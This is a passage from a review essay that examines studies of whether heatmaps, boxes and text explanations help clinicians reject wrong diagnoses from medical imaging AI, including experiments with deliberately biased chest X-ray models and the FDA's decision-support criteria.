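That judgment was probably too harsh on the model's diagnoses. A radiologist who would misread 12 of 100 similar scans could expect the model to get 11 of those 12 right, if its mistakes were unrelated to the radiologist's. Rejecting the model would waste that help. The paper doesn't mention telling the radiologists how accurate the model was, so they may have had little except the maps to judge it by. If the maps don't reflect what the model used, an odd map is poor evidence that the diagnosis is wrong.

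There was still reason for caution, because the researchers tested the model on new patients from the same collection of scans used in training. The model also only had to tell diseased muscle from healthy muscle, whereas the hard part in practice is telling distal myopathy from other neuromuscular diseases.

The collection also contained a possible shortcut for the model. T1 scans, one of two kinds of MRI in the study, made up 70 percent of the diseased images but only 47 percent of the healthy ones. Labeling every T1 scan diseased and every other scan healthy would be right 60 percent of the time, far below the model's 95 percent. This shortcut therefore can't explain the model's success, but a better heatmap might have helped radiologists rule out other shortcuts.

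*Cross-modal triage network* (Ghulam, Mittal and Ukwatta, 2026) describes a model that sorts chest X-rays by urgency, using the image and the referring doctor's reason for ordering it. The model's attention weights form a heatmap over the X-ray. A radiologist graded 116 of these heatmaps and judged the highlighted location clinically acceptable in 54.3 percent of them.

The model agreed closely with labels that software had extracted from radiology reports (weighted kappa 0.93), but much less with the radiologist's own judgement of urgency in 100 cases (kappa 0.14). Some of this gap may have arisen because the radiologist didn't see the referring doctor's text and because fixed rules had set the urgency labels. Even so, the fact that many of the heatmaps looked right gave clinicians little reason to trust the model.

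The heatmaps also covered the X-ray, which mattered less to the model's performance than the text. In validation tests, a text-only version scored 0.908, an image-only version scored 0.395, and the full model scored 0.909. Highlighting the right area of the X-ray therefore explains little about why the model classified a case as urgent.

### Decisions that the studies did not measure

None of the three 2025 studies reports whether participants followed correct advice and rejected wrong advice. Hou and Wang asked for opinions and rankings, Carvallo and colleagues asked about helpfulness, and Abbaspour Onari and colleagues asked about trust after participants had seen all five maps. These answers are not enough to calculate relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance, or to tell whether trust was higher when the model was right.

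The low ratings don't show how the highlights affect clinicians' decisions. Clinicians who dislike a display may ignore it, in which case it does little harm, or they may be swayed by it anyway. In Panigutti and colleagues' experiment, healthcare workers moved further towards the AI's prediction when they saw an explanation, although many were unhappy with the explanation. An odd highlight could even help if it made clinicians check a prediction that turned out to be wrong.

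Testing this requires showing physicians some wrong advice, as Wagner and Schlippe (2026) did in *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*. They surveyed 33 physicians about several kinds of explanation, and half of the participants trusted the false diagnoses. The survey did not test attention weights, but it shows that a study can miss misplaced trust if it only asks physicians which explanation they like.

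Several pathology studies have asked experts only whether attention heatmaps mark the right tissue. In *Towards reliable morphological subtyping and cancer detection on Barrett's esophagus pathology*, a pathologist reviewed heatmaps for four slides and found that they covered only some of the relevant areas. The two pathologists in *Leveraging deep learning for prognostic stratification of hepatocellular carcinoma using histopathological images* didn't know what the model had predicted, so they could judge which areas the heatmaps highlighted but not whether the heatmaps would have made them accept the prediction.

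Other researchers did record decisions, but they gave clinicians the heatmap and the AI's answer together. In *A Weakly Supervised Deep Learning Model and Human–Machine Fusion for Accurate Grading*, two pathologists graded 445 kidney cancer slides unaided and then with the model's diagnosis and attention heatmap. Any change in their grades could have come from the diagnosis alone.

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* that eight radiologists detected a larger share of cancers with help from a model that uses attention to link image regions to standard descriptions of a lesion. But radiologists who call more lesions malignant will also detect more cancers, so higher sensitivity alone doesn't show that they became better at telling the model's correct advice from its mistakes.

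## Heatmaps from deliberately biased models: acute respiratory failure

One way to test whether clinicians can tell good advice from bad is to give them a model that is wrong in a known way. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) did this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* with 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants who treat hospital patients in 13 US states. The explanations were Grad-CAM heatmaps on chest X-rays, not attention weights.

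The patients in the study had acute respiratory failure, a breathing emergency that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) can bring on. Some patients have more than one of these diseases and some have none of them, and each disease needs a different drug. Participants read short descriptions of real patients, with symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray, and judged how likely each disease was. The online survey had three parts:

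1. Two patients came without AI advice, to establish baseline accuracy.
2. Six patients came with an AI score from 0 to 100 for each disease. For three of them a standard model supplied the scores, and for the other three one of the scores came from a biased model.
3. One patient came with advice from an imaginary colleague.

The researchers randomly assigned 231 clinicians to see the scores alone and 226 to see heatmaps as well. A heatmap appeared whenever a score was above 50. Participants did not know which kind of model they were seeing.

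### How the researchers built the biased models

The trial's registration entry, trials.co's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, describes three biased models. The first always gave a high score for pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older. The second did the same for heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more, and the third for COPD if software had applied a particular filter to the X-ray. Each participant saw scores from only one biased model, and the scores for the other two diseases came from the standard model.

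The researchers trained a network to predict age and presented it to the clinicians as a pneumonia detector, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. Its heatmaps therefore highlighted signs of age, such as low bone density. In one published example, the colour covers the collarbones, ribs and spine of a patient who did not have pneumonia. Michael Sjoding, one of the researchers, told Axios that the heart failure model's heatmaps highlighted body fat (*AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, 2023).

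Real models could learn similar shortcuts. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (2020) found that a network can recognise age, sex and body mass index from a single chest X-ray with an AUC of at least 0.90. If most of the older patients in a training set had pneumonia, a network could score well by detecting signs of age in the bones.

This was an unusually favourable test for heatmaps because the models used the wrong part of the image, and the heatmaps showed it. Many other errors don't show up in a saliency map. Sarah Jabbour, the study's first author, told The Hospitalist that the team thought the explanations were obvious and expected participants to notice that the model wasn't working properly.

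### What happened to accuracy

The table combines the changes that Jabbour and colleagues reported with the accuracy figures in AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

| Advice | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.0% | |
| Standard model, scores only | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model, with heatmaps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
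| Biased model, scores only | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model, with heatmaps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The confidence interval for the baseline was 68.3 to 77.8 percent. With the biased models, clinicians who saw heatmaps did 2.3 points better than those who saw only scores, but the difference was not significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2).

Most of the loss came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed a disease the patient did not have. This is to be expected because the faults could only add false alarms. On a ward, a clinician making such an error might give antibiotics to an 85-year-old whose real problem was heart failure.

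The 11.3-point fall in accuracy may understate how far clinicians followed the biased model's advice. The registered outcome counts all three diagnoses for each patient, but the model was biased on only one. On that definition, accuracy on the affected diagnosis must have fallen much further, unless the bias also made clinicians less accurate on the other two.

Accuracy was slightly higher with heatmaps than without them, by 1.5 points for the standard model and 2.3 points for the biased one. If heatmaps had only made clinicians more likely to agree with the model, accuracy would have risen with the standard model and fallen with the biased one. Heatmaps could have helped clinicians judge the advice better, but the pattern could also be due to chance. For the standard model, the gains over baseline with and without heatmaps have heavily overlapping intervals, so the 1.5-point difference is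 weak evidence that heatmaps helped even there.

The study is therefore poor evidence that heatmaps make over-reliance worse. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which argues for verifying AI output instead of explaining it, cites the 9.1-point fall in accuracy with heatmaps in a passage about the harms of transparency. But accuracy fell by 11.3 points without heatmaps, so the harm came from the biased scores, and the heatmaps did little to prevent it.

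### Why the odd heatmaps gave so little protection

To benefit from a heatmap over the collarbones, a clinician must know that the colour marks what affected the score, see that collarbones are not evidence of pneumonia, and conclude that the score is unreliable. They must then make the diagnosis without it, which is hard, since unaided clinicians get about a quarter of these judgements wrong.

Many participants were poorly prepared for the third step. About two-thirds did not know that AI models can be systematically biased against particular groups of patients (66.7 percent), and only 31.6 percent had used a decision support tool before. A doctor who has never heard of a model using age as a shortcut might think a highlighted collarbone is a quirk of the display. That would be understandable, because heatmaps for correct findings on chest X-rays are often misplaced too.

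Jabbour also said that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. According to Healthcare Dive, the researchers suggested that participants needed more practice with the explanations, and that an image might be a poor way to describe what a model is doing. A sentence such as "this score is based mainly on bone density" would save the clinician from having to interpret an image and make it easier to understand what the explanation is meant to communicate.

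Experiments outside medicine support this account. Vasconcelos (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, gave people AI advice on routes through a maze. People over-relied on the AI less when the explanation made its mistakes easier to see, for instance by colouring the place where its route crossed a wall. Anyone can see that a route through a wall is wrong, whereas recognising that a highlighted collarbone is wrong requires knowing what the heatmap's colours mean.

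It may also matter whether people know which fault to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) asked 200 people to judge a dog-breed classifier and warned only some of them about possible misleading signals. Jabbour and colleagues gave their participants no such warning, and most doctors using a new tool wouldn't get one either.

### Objections to the study

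The study's main weakness is its low statistical power. The interval for the heatmaps' effect implies a standard error of about 2.5 points. A study has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true effect of about 2.8 standard errors, which here is 7 points. Heatmaps would have had to undo more than 60 percent of the damage for the study to detect their benefit reliably.

The published conclusion that heatmaps "did not mitigate this harmful effect" is therefore too strong. The researchers had hypothesised that heatmaps would help clinicians partially recover their performance, and the data are compatible with a partial recovery of up to 7.2 points, as well as with slight harm. The data do rule out, with reasonable confidence, a full return to baseline. The registration dates from October 2023, more than eight months after data collection ended, so it can't show that the researchers chose their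 hypothesis and outcomes in advance.

Jabbour and colleagues acknowledged that a web survey differs from clinical work. On a ward, a doctor can re-examine the patient, order another test or ask a radiologist. A doctor who used the tool for months might also notice that it found pneumonia in everyone over 80, a pattern that three patients are too few to reveal. But hospital work could also make such errors worse. In an editorial published with the study, *Automation Bias and Assistive AI*, Khera, Simon and Ross (2023) expected time pressure to compound them, according to AuntMinnie.

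The participants were young (median age 34) and were not radiologists, who might have understood the heatmaps better, but hospital doctors are the ones who would use such a tool to choose a treatment. The study also tested only one style of heatmap, so it is weak evidence about written explanations or maps that compare several possible diagnoses.

The survey did not record a first answer before showing the advice, so researchers cannot use it to calculate relative AI reliance or relative self-reliance. The baseline patients always came first, so practice or fatigue could have affected comparisons with baseline. This would not bias the comparison between clinicians with and without heatmaps, since both groups went through the stages in the same order.

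*In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) accepts that explanations such as heatmaps may not reveal a model's shortcuts, but argues that they can still help users tell correct outputs from wrong ones. It cites an experiment in which radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with saliency maps than with the AI's output alone, and were more likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong. This is compatible with the result of the acute respiratory failure study, because a radiologist can check a highlighted patch of lung for a lesion directly but has to infer something about the model from a highlighted collarbone.

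Suman Pal, a hospital physician who was not involved in the study, told The Hospitalist that researchers should explore how to train clinicians to recognise AI's limitations. A later experiment from the same group offers a little evidence about experience, though not about training. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall but Increases False Negatives*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) gave 259 clinicians similar patients and AI scores without heatmaps. Wrong scores cut the accuracy of treatment decisions from 62 to 50 percent. Accuracy fell by 9 points among clinicians who had used decision support before and by 12 points among those who had not, so experience gave little protection. These subgroups were small, and the experienced clinicians also differed in age and profession.

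The main purpose of that experiment was to test a different remedy, which is to hide wrong scores instead of explaining them. In place of each hidden score, clinicians saw a message that the model deferred to them:

| | No AI | Wrong scores shown | Wrong scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment accuracy | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given (false positive rate) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
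| Needed treatments missed (false negative rate) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Hiding the scores eliminated the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken a missing score for a disease as a sign that the patient did not have it, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The test also favored hiding scores, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which ones to hide, whereas a real tool would have to estimate which of its scores were wrong.

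### The FDA's independent-review criterion

Jabbour and colleagues designed their study partly in response to US regulators, who had encouraged developers to show clinicians the reasoning behind AI advice. A law of 2016, the 21st Century Cures Act, exempts some decision support software from regulation as a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), in the version issued on 29 January 2026, explains how the agency (FDA) applies the law's four criteria. In brief, exempt software must:

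1. not acquire, process or analyse medical images or certain signals, such as heart tracings;
2. display, analyse or print medical information;
3. support or provide recommendations to a health professional;
4. enable the professional to "independently review the basis" of a recommendation, so that they do not rely primarily on it.

The fourth criterion assumes that clinicians who can review the basis of a recommendation will use their own judgement. In the 2023 experiment, the heatmap showed part of that basis, which was plainly irrelevant to the disease. Most of the damage from the biased model remained, which suggests that showing clinicians the basis for bad advice does not ensure that they will reject the advice.

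Software that reads chest X-rays fails the first criterion and remains a regulated device, whatever explanation it provides, so the study doesn't show that the FDA exempted a dangerous product. Such software might also fail the fourth criterion, because the FDA holds that clinicians are unlikely to have time for an independent review when a decision is critical and time-sensitive. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support CDS software guidance* (2026) notes that the agency moved this limit from the third criterion to the fourth but still has not clarified which decisions count as time-critical.

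The guidance recognises automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, and warns that it increases in urgent situations. But Jabbour and colleagues' participants followed bad advice in an online survey, with no patient in front of them, so urgency can't be the whole explanation.

The FDA also recommends that developers describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, which patients the data came from, and for which groups its accuracy is untested or highly variable. A doctor who read that a pneumonia model was unreliable in patients over 80 would not need to infer this from a heatmap that highlighted the collarbone. The experiment did not test whether such a warning would have changed clinicians' decisions.

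## Heatmaps compared with other explanations on radiographs

The experiment with biased models compared heatmaps with scores alone, so it did not test whether another kind of explanation would have protected clinicians better. Four research groups have tried several kinds of feedback on X-rays, and all four included wrong advice. Two used heatmaps they describe as Grad-CAM, one used boxes prepared by radiologists, and one used heatmaps, boxes and texts modelled on published systems. None of the four displayed true attention weights.

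### Boxes, comparison images and "simple trust"

Drew Prinster, Amama Mahmood and their colleagues tested two kinds of explanation on 220 physicians, according to *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America. One was a box around a patch of lung, which shows the doctor where to look. The other was a comparison image, a typical X-ray of the suggested disease placed beside the patient's own, and the doctor has to judge how alike the two are. Of the physicians, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine.

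Each physician read eight chest X-rays. They first looked at the image alone, then saw a diagnosis from a simulated AI tool, with a confidence figure and an explanation. They could accept, modify or reject the diagnosis, which was right for six X-rays and wrong for two. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to see either boxes or comparison images for all eight X-rays. They call the boxes local explanations, because the boxes concern the X-ray being read, and the comparison images global explanations, because the images illustrate how the tool works in general.

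Radiologists, not an AI model, prepared the boxes and chose the comparison images to imitate the output of a very good tool. The results therefore apply to marked regions as a way of presenting advice. Real heatmaps are usually blurrier and often in the wrong place.

| Advice | Accuracy with boxes | Accuracy with comparison images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

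The 7.5-point advantage of boxes with correct advice was statistically significant. The 2.5-point disadvantage with wrong advice could easily be chance (p = 0.39), but the study had little power to detect a real disadvantage because each physician saw only two wrong suggestions. Taken at face value, these figures favour boxes for any tool that is right more than a quarter of the time. However, all advice in the study came with an explanation, so the boxes may have helped physicians or the comparison images may have hindered them.

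The difference between the rows is far larger than that between the columns. Physicians who received wrong advice got about three-quarters of the diagnoses wrong with either explanation. Some of those diagnoses would have been wrong without the advice, but RSNA's account of the procedure doesn't mention a diagnosis made before the advice, which would show how many.

Prinster's team also proposed a measure called simple trust, based on how quickly a physician agrees with or rejects the advice in the final diagnosis. Quick agreement gives a large positive score, quick rejection gives a large negative one, and a slow decision gives a score near zero. The team describes the measure roughly as "reliance without verification". Simple trust was higher with boxes than with comparison images, whether the advice was correct or wrong, and the researchers warn that boxes could therefore increase over-reliance.

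The score depends on both how often physicians agree with the advice and how fast they work. If each agreement counts as +1 and each rejection as −1, a doctor who agrees with three suggestions in four and spends 23 seconds on each has an average score of (0.75 − 0.25) / 23, or 0.022 per second. At 19 seconds each, the score is 0.026, about a fifth higher, although the rate of agreement is the same. Physicians in the study spent roughly 23 seconds on advice with comparison images and 19 seconds on advice with boxes.

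Looking at a box takes less time than comparing two X-rays, and a box can also speed up checking by showing where to look. A higher score therefore doesn't prove that physicians skipped the check. The score also measures behaviour, whereas trust usually means an attitude. The warning about over-reliance is reasonable, but the accuracy figures for wrong advice support it only weakly.

The difference between boxes and comparison images also depended on the confidence figure shown with the advice. When the advice was correct, boxes outperformed comparison images among non-radiologists only if the figure was high (80 to 94 percent), and among radiologists only if it was low (65 to 79 percent). Perhaps a neat box with a high figure swayed non-radiologists, while a vague comparison image with a low figure made radiologists wary. The researchers had picked the figures at random, so they were unrelated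 to whether the advice was correct.

### When a good explanation accompanies wrong advice

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) examined wrong diagnoses with sensible explanations and correct diagnoses with poor ones. The participants were 85 doctors and medical students, mostly from the United Kingdom and Romania. They had training in chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists, though some were training to be.

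Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's advice alone, advice with a Grad-CAM heatmap, advice with a written explanation, and advice with both. The advice was a single finding, such as pneumonia, which participants rated as not present, maybe present or definitely present. The same image classifier supplied all the advice and was right 70 percent of the time in every condition, though participants believed they were working with four different AI models.

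The heatmaps and the text explanations came from different parts of the system. Each heatmap started as a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell covered about a fiftieth of the X-ray. The text was generated by a language component trained on sentences from real radiology reports. Its input included the predicted finding, which it had to explain even if the classifier was wrong, for example when it incorrectly predicted pneumonia.

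Three radiologists judged whether each finding was really there and rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct clinical information it contained. This rating measures clinical content, not faithfulness, and a heatmap over a real opacity could score well even if the opacity was not pneumonia. Kayser and colleagues split the ratings at the median and named the four combinations:

| | Poorly rated explanation | Well-rated explanation |
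|---|---|---|
| **Wrong advice** | Revealing: the explanation may expose the error | Misleading: the explanation makes the error look sound |
| **Correct advice** | Confusing: the explanation casts doubt on a good answer | Convincing: the explanation supports a good answer |

The researchers rated the advice and the explanation separately but did not vary them independently. They selected 80 of 160 real system outputs so that every rating level was well represented, but explanations of wrong advice still scored much lower. The rating procedure may have contributed to this, because the radiologists first judged whether the finding was present and may have been harsh about the explanation of a diagnosis they had just rejected. If they thought the finding was present, they rated how correctly the explanation accounted for it. If not, they rated how correctly the explanation showed findings that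 would have been relevant.

Comparing well-rated with poorly rated explanations therefore partly means comparing different X-rays. Comparisons between heatmaps, text and the two combined are less affected by this problem, because the researchers spread every X-ray evenly across the four conditions.

Across all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly in accuracy. Differences in opposite directions had cancelled out:

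| Cases | Comparison | Difference in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | Text against heatmap | −6.2 |
| Wrong advice | Text against both together | −7.3 |
| Correct advice, poorly rated explanation | Text against heatmap | +6.6 |
| Correct advice, poorly rated explanation | Text against both together | +5.7 |
| Misleading or confusing | Heatmap against no explanation | −4.9 |
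| Misleading or confusing | Both together against no explanation | −3.9 (p = 0.06) |
| Revealing or convincing | Both together against no explanation | +4.3 or +6.3 (the paper gives both) |

The first four rows suggest that text explanations made people agree more with the advice. Participants agreed 67.3 percent of the time when the advice came with text, against an average of 63.8 percent in the other conditions. The added agreement helped when the advice was right but hurt when it was wrong. In the misleading cases, where a well-rated text accompanied wrong advice, participants were 10.1 percent more likely to agree than with no explanation.

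By contrast, participants did about 5 points worse with heatmaps when the heatmap's quality did not match the advice, and the published differences imply that they did at most about 2 points better when it did match. In the revealing and convincing cases, participants did better with a heatmap and text together than with either alone. The boost from the combination remained significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, but some of their other results did not.

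A doctor can't tell a convincing explanation from a misleading one without knowing the diagnosis, so the benefit depends on how often poor explanations accompany poor advice. The radiologists in Kayser and colleagues' study saw a strong link between the two, whereas Chapagai and colleagues found only a weak one using a cruder automatic score. The radiologists may have exaggerated the link because they had already decided on the diagnosis.

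### What readers like and what helps them

After the experiment, Kayser and colleagues' participants ranked the four conditions from 1 (best) to 4. Text had an average rank of 1.85, text with heatmaps 2.05, no explanation 2.98 and heatmaps alone 3.11. Participants also estimated each model's accuracy, and rated the one with heatmaps 17 percent lower than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate. Their trust depended on the style of the explanation, and they preferred text, which led them to accept more wrong advice.

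Heatmaps were just as unpopular in Wagner and Schlippe's May 2026 survey. About half of its 33 participants were assistant physicians, and 15 percent were medical students. Only 12 percent worked in radiology. Participants rated nine options: no explanation, a heatmap, a box, a written report, a chatbot conversation, and the four possible pairings of an image with a text. The table shows the average ratings for some of these on a scale of 1 to 5.

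| Display | Understandable | Complete | Speeds up diagnosis | Usable in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 3.24 | 1.85 | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Heatmap | 2.73 | 2.03 | 2.06 | 2.42 |
| Box | 3.67 | 2.91 | 3.36 | 3.55 |
| Report | 3.70 | 3.24 | 3.06 | 3.36 |
| Box and report | 4.18 | 3.91 | 3.82 | 3.88 |

Participants rated the heatmap lower than having no explanation on three of the four questions. A box and a heatmap both mark a location, but a box has a clear edge and looks like something a colleague might draw, which could explain much of the difference in their ratings.

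Participants saw one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis with each display. They made the most false diagnoses with heatmaps. This is weak evidence against heatmaps, because two X-rays per display are too few to separate the effect of the display from the difficulty of the images. The paper does not mention rotating the X-rays among displays, so the heatmaps may have been shown with a difficult pair.

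It is also unclear what kind of mistake the heatmaps encouraged. With the box and report, the display participants liked best, 32 percent of diagnoses were false and 20 percent partly false. Those percentages match 21 and 13 answers out of 66, but neither matches a whole number of answers out of 33, so Wagner and Schlippe probably pooled the cases with correct and incorrect advice. If they did the same for heatmaps, participants may have accepted wrong diagnoses because of the heatmap, or rejected correct ones because the heatmap looked odd. The heatmaps' low ratings make the second explanation quite possible.

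Text explanations can reveal an error, as one of the survey's published examples shows. The AI diagnoses atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, but the report given as its explanation describes a small pneumothorax, which is air around the lung, and doesn't mention atelectasis. A doctor who read both would notice the contradiction. The text in Kayser and colleagues' experiment was less likely to contradict the diagnosis, because the system wrote it to fit the predicted finding.

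Radiologists may see heatmaps more favourably. In interviews for *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists named the heatmap and the confidence level as the most essential features of a chest X-ray tool. One said the heatmap "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw". Heatmaps may therefore make radiologists more confident without necessarily improving their decisions. Some of the radiologists wanted the tool to explain why it had reached its conclusion as well as show where it had found something.

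Experience seems to help physicians recognise bad advice, at least when they rate it. In Prinster's experiment, physicians rated the usefulness of each piece of advice on a scale from −4 to 4. Radiologists rated correct advice 1.23 points higher than wrong advice, while other physicians rated it only 0.39 points higher. The type of explanation had no detectable effect on these ratings, though it changed how often physicians were right.

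### Radiographers who saw the heatmap before the diagnosis

In the studies described so far, clinicians saw the heatmap or box together with a diagnosis. Two experiments led by Clare Rainey at Ulster University showed radiographers the heatmap first and the AI's diagnosis afterwards. Radiographers take X-rays, and in the United Kingdom some, called reporting radiographers, have extra training and write the diagnostic reports. Both papers call their heatmaps Grad-CAM but also cite a different technique for making them, so the method is not entirely certain.

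Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers’ interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 12 reporting radiographers. Each read 18 examinations of the arm, hand or shoulder, marked any abnormality, and then said whether the heatmap agreed with the marks. They gave 144 such ratings for images that they considered abnormal:

- In 22.2 percent, the heatmap agreed with everything they had marked.
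- In 31.9 percent, it agreed with part of it.
- In 45.8 percent, it agreed with none of it.

The radiographers' majority diagnosis matched the AI's "abnormal" or "normal" on 26 of 30 examinations, so the heatmaps often looked wrong to the radiographers even when they agreed with the AI's diagnosis. Because the researchers used this majority diagnosis as the reference, the study can't show how often the AI or the radiographers were right.

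Radiographers rated their trust in the tool from 0 to 5, and they gave higher ratings when the heatmap matched their own marks (a rank correlation of 0.58) and when the tool's verdict matched theirs (0.37). Trusting a tool because it agrees works well as long as the radiographer's own reading is correct. But when the radiographer has missed a fracture, a heatmap that marks it will look like a mistake, and trust will fall just when the tool could have helped. The study could not test this case properly, because the radiographers compared heatmaps with their marks only on images where they had found something.

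Radiographers said they would change their diagnosis in only 2 of 216 responses, and that they might in another 35. They had few opportunities to switch, since they disagreed outright with the AI in only 23 responses. Even if both changes came from those 23, they would have switched in about 9 percent of them, a rate similar to that of the dermatologists who rarely took the AI's advice. The radiographers' trust in the tool was unrelated to whether they said they would switch.

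The second experiment had a proper reference diagnosis and a much less accurate AI. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis, decision switching*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers on arm and hand X-rays from an Australian hospital. Three to five experts had already reported on the X-rays. The AI had done well on the images used to develop it, but was right on only 12 of these 21 examinations. Each participant read three of the examinations. The table gives their accuracy at each stage.

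| Group and AI verdict | Before any AI feedback | After the heatmap | After the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, AI correct | 44.3% | 40.8% | 57.3% |
| Students, AI wrong | 59.0% | 53.3% | 49.4% |
| Qualified, AI correct | 50.5% | 52.6% | 65.2% |
| Qualified, AI wrong | 68.6% | 65.5% | 64.3% |

Both groups moved towards the AI's answer after seeing its verdict, which came with a confidence percentage. Students gained 13.0 points over their first reading when the verdict was correct and lost 9.6 when it was wrong. Qualified radiographers gained 14.7 and lost 4.3. Across both groups combined, only the improvement with a correct verdict was statistically significant.

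The heatmap alone helped little. On examinations with an abnormality, accuracy fell significantly, from about 66 to 58 percent, after the heatmap appeared, then rose to 72 percent after the AI's verdict. One likely reason is that every image had a heatmap, including the normal ones. Without the verdict, a bright patch over the wrist could mean that the AI had found a fracture there, or only that this area had mattered most to a verdict of "normal".

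The gain after the verdict may be partly an artefact. Participants gave their first two answers about single images and the last about a whole examination, after seeing all its images again. A fracture may be visible from one angle but not another, so a whole examination can be easier to judge. Viewing conditions were also poor, with 43 percent of participants using a mobile phone and only 3 percent a diagnostic workstation. Their initial accuracy was about 52 percent on a yes-or-no question, so they had little reason to stick with their first answers.

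Students said they had changed their minds in 23.5 percent of responses after the heatmap and 32.7 percent after the verdict, compared with 14.3 and 19.3 percent for reporting radiographers. These are shares of all responses, so they are not comparable with a switch rate based on disagreements.

Average trust fell during the study, from 4.1 to 3.4 out of 5 among students and from 3.9 to 3.2 among qualified radiographers. Rainey and colleagues take this as a sign that participants noticed the AI was fallible. Lower trust was appropriate, since the tool was right 57 percent of the time. However, 16 of the 94 participants gave no final rating, and they may have differed from the rest. Despite the drop in trust, both groups were less accurate after seeing the AI's wrong verdicts than before.

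### Why persuasive explanations don't stop wrong advice

In all four lines of work, wrong advice still misled many readers, and explanations that people found clear or convincing did not reliably protect them. The evidence that persuasive explanations make this worse is uneven. The best evidence comes from Kayser and colleagues, who compared well-rated text explanations against no explanation and found that the text increased agreement with wrong advice. Prinster's team found that readers agreed with advice faster when it came with boxes, but found no clear loss of accuracy. Wagner and Schlippe found that half of their participants trusted false diagnoses, but did not establish which display caused this.

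In Rainey's second experiment, the persuasive part was the AI's answer, shown with its confidence figure. For one examination with an abnormality, the AI gave the wrong answer with 99.3 percent confidence.

Highlighting a region was the more persuasive option in Prinster's experiment but was less persuasive than text in Kayser's. The results may differ because Prinster's physicians saw tidy boxes prepared by radiologists, whereas Kayser's participants saw heatmaps stretched from 49 cells. Readers appear to respond to how competent an explanation looks, whatever its form. If so, sharper and better-placed heatmaps could make both correct and wrong advice easier to accept.

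Explanations designed to provoke doubt may work better. In Ud Din and colleagues' review, two of the six imaging studies that explicitly tested safety found a benefit, and both included a safeguard. One used "frictional" AI, which deliberately makes it harder to accept advice without thinking, and the other used contrasting "judicial" explanations. Two other studies found harm, including one in which clinicians accepted 86 percent of deliberate misclassifications.

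The combination of text and heatmap in Kayser and colleagues' experiment may have worked partly as a check of this kind. A reader who saw "opacity in the right lower lobe" beside a heatmap over the left lung had a reason to question the explanations. But both explanations depend on the same image network, so they can contain the same mistake.

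## Skin lesions: trust and confidence compared with accuracy

The largest study to measure trust, confidence and accuracy in the same clinicians is in dermatology. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) asked 116 clinicians to decide whether magnified photographs showed a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). The clinicians worked first without AI, then with an AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and an explanation. Trust and confidence rose in the last round, but accuracy hardly changed.

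### Explanations in a dermatologist's terms

The researchers built the explanations into the model. Fourteen dermatologists reviewed 3,611 images with known diagnoses, chose from a fixed list the features that justified each diagnosis, and outlined them on the images. Grey patterns and black dots near the edge, for instance, are evidence of melanoma. The network learned to predict these features, and the software diagnoses melanoma when it detects at least two melanoma features.

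Training also shaped the model's Grad-CAM maps. It minimised a total error with two parts:

L = L_C + 10 · L_A

L_C is large when the network predicts the wrong features, and L_A is large when the Grad-CAM map for a feature misses the dermatologists' outline. The network therefore learned to produce maps that look right to dermatologists, without losing accuracy. Its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on melanomas and on moles) was 81 percent, compared with 80 percent for a similar network trained without the outlines.

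With this design, an explanation is likely to look sensible even when the diagnosis is wrong, because every false alarm comes with at least two named signs of melanoma. But a dermatologist can check the marked spot for the sign, which is easier than guessing what a coloured patch means.

Participants saw a white outline around the most influential region for each feature, with the feature's name and a note beside it on whether the evidence for that feature was strong or weak. The researchers chose outlines over a heatmap because the dermatologists advising them had complained that a heatmap's colours hid the lesion.

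### More trust, about the same accuracy

Each clinician diagnosed the same 15 images, including one repeat, in each of the three rounds. The researchers did not tell them the images were the same, and at least two weeks passed between rounds. Participants rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 10, and in the last two rounds they also rated their trust in the AI's decision. The average ratings below combine the averages that Chanda and colleagues report for the AI's more and less certain predictions.

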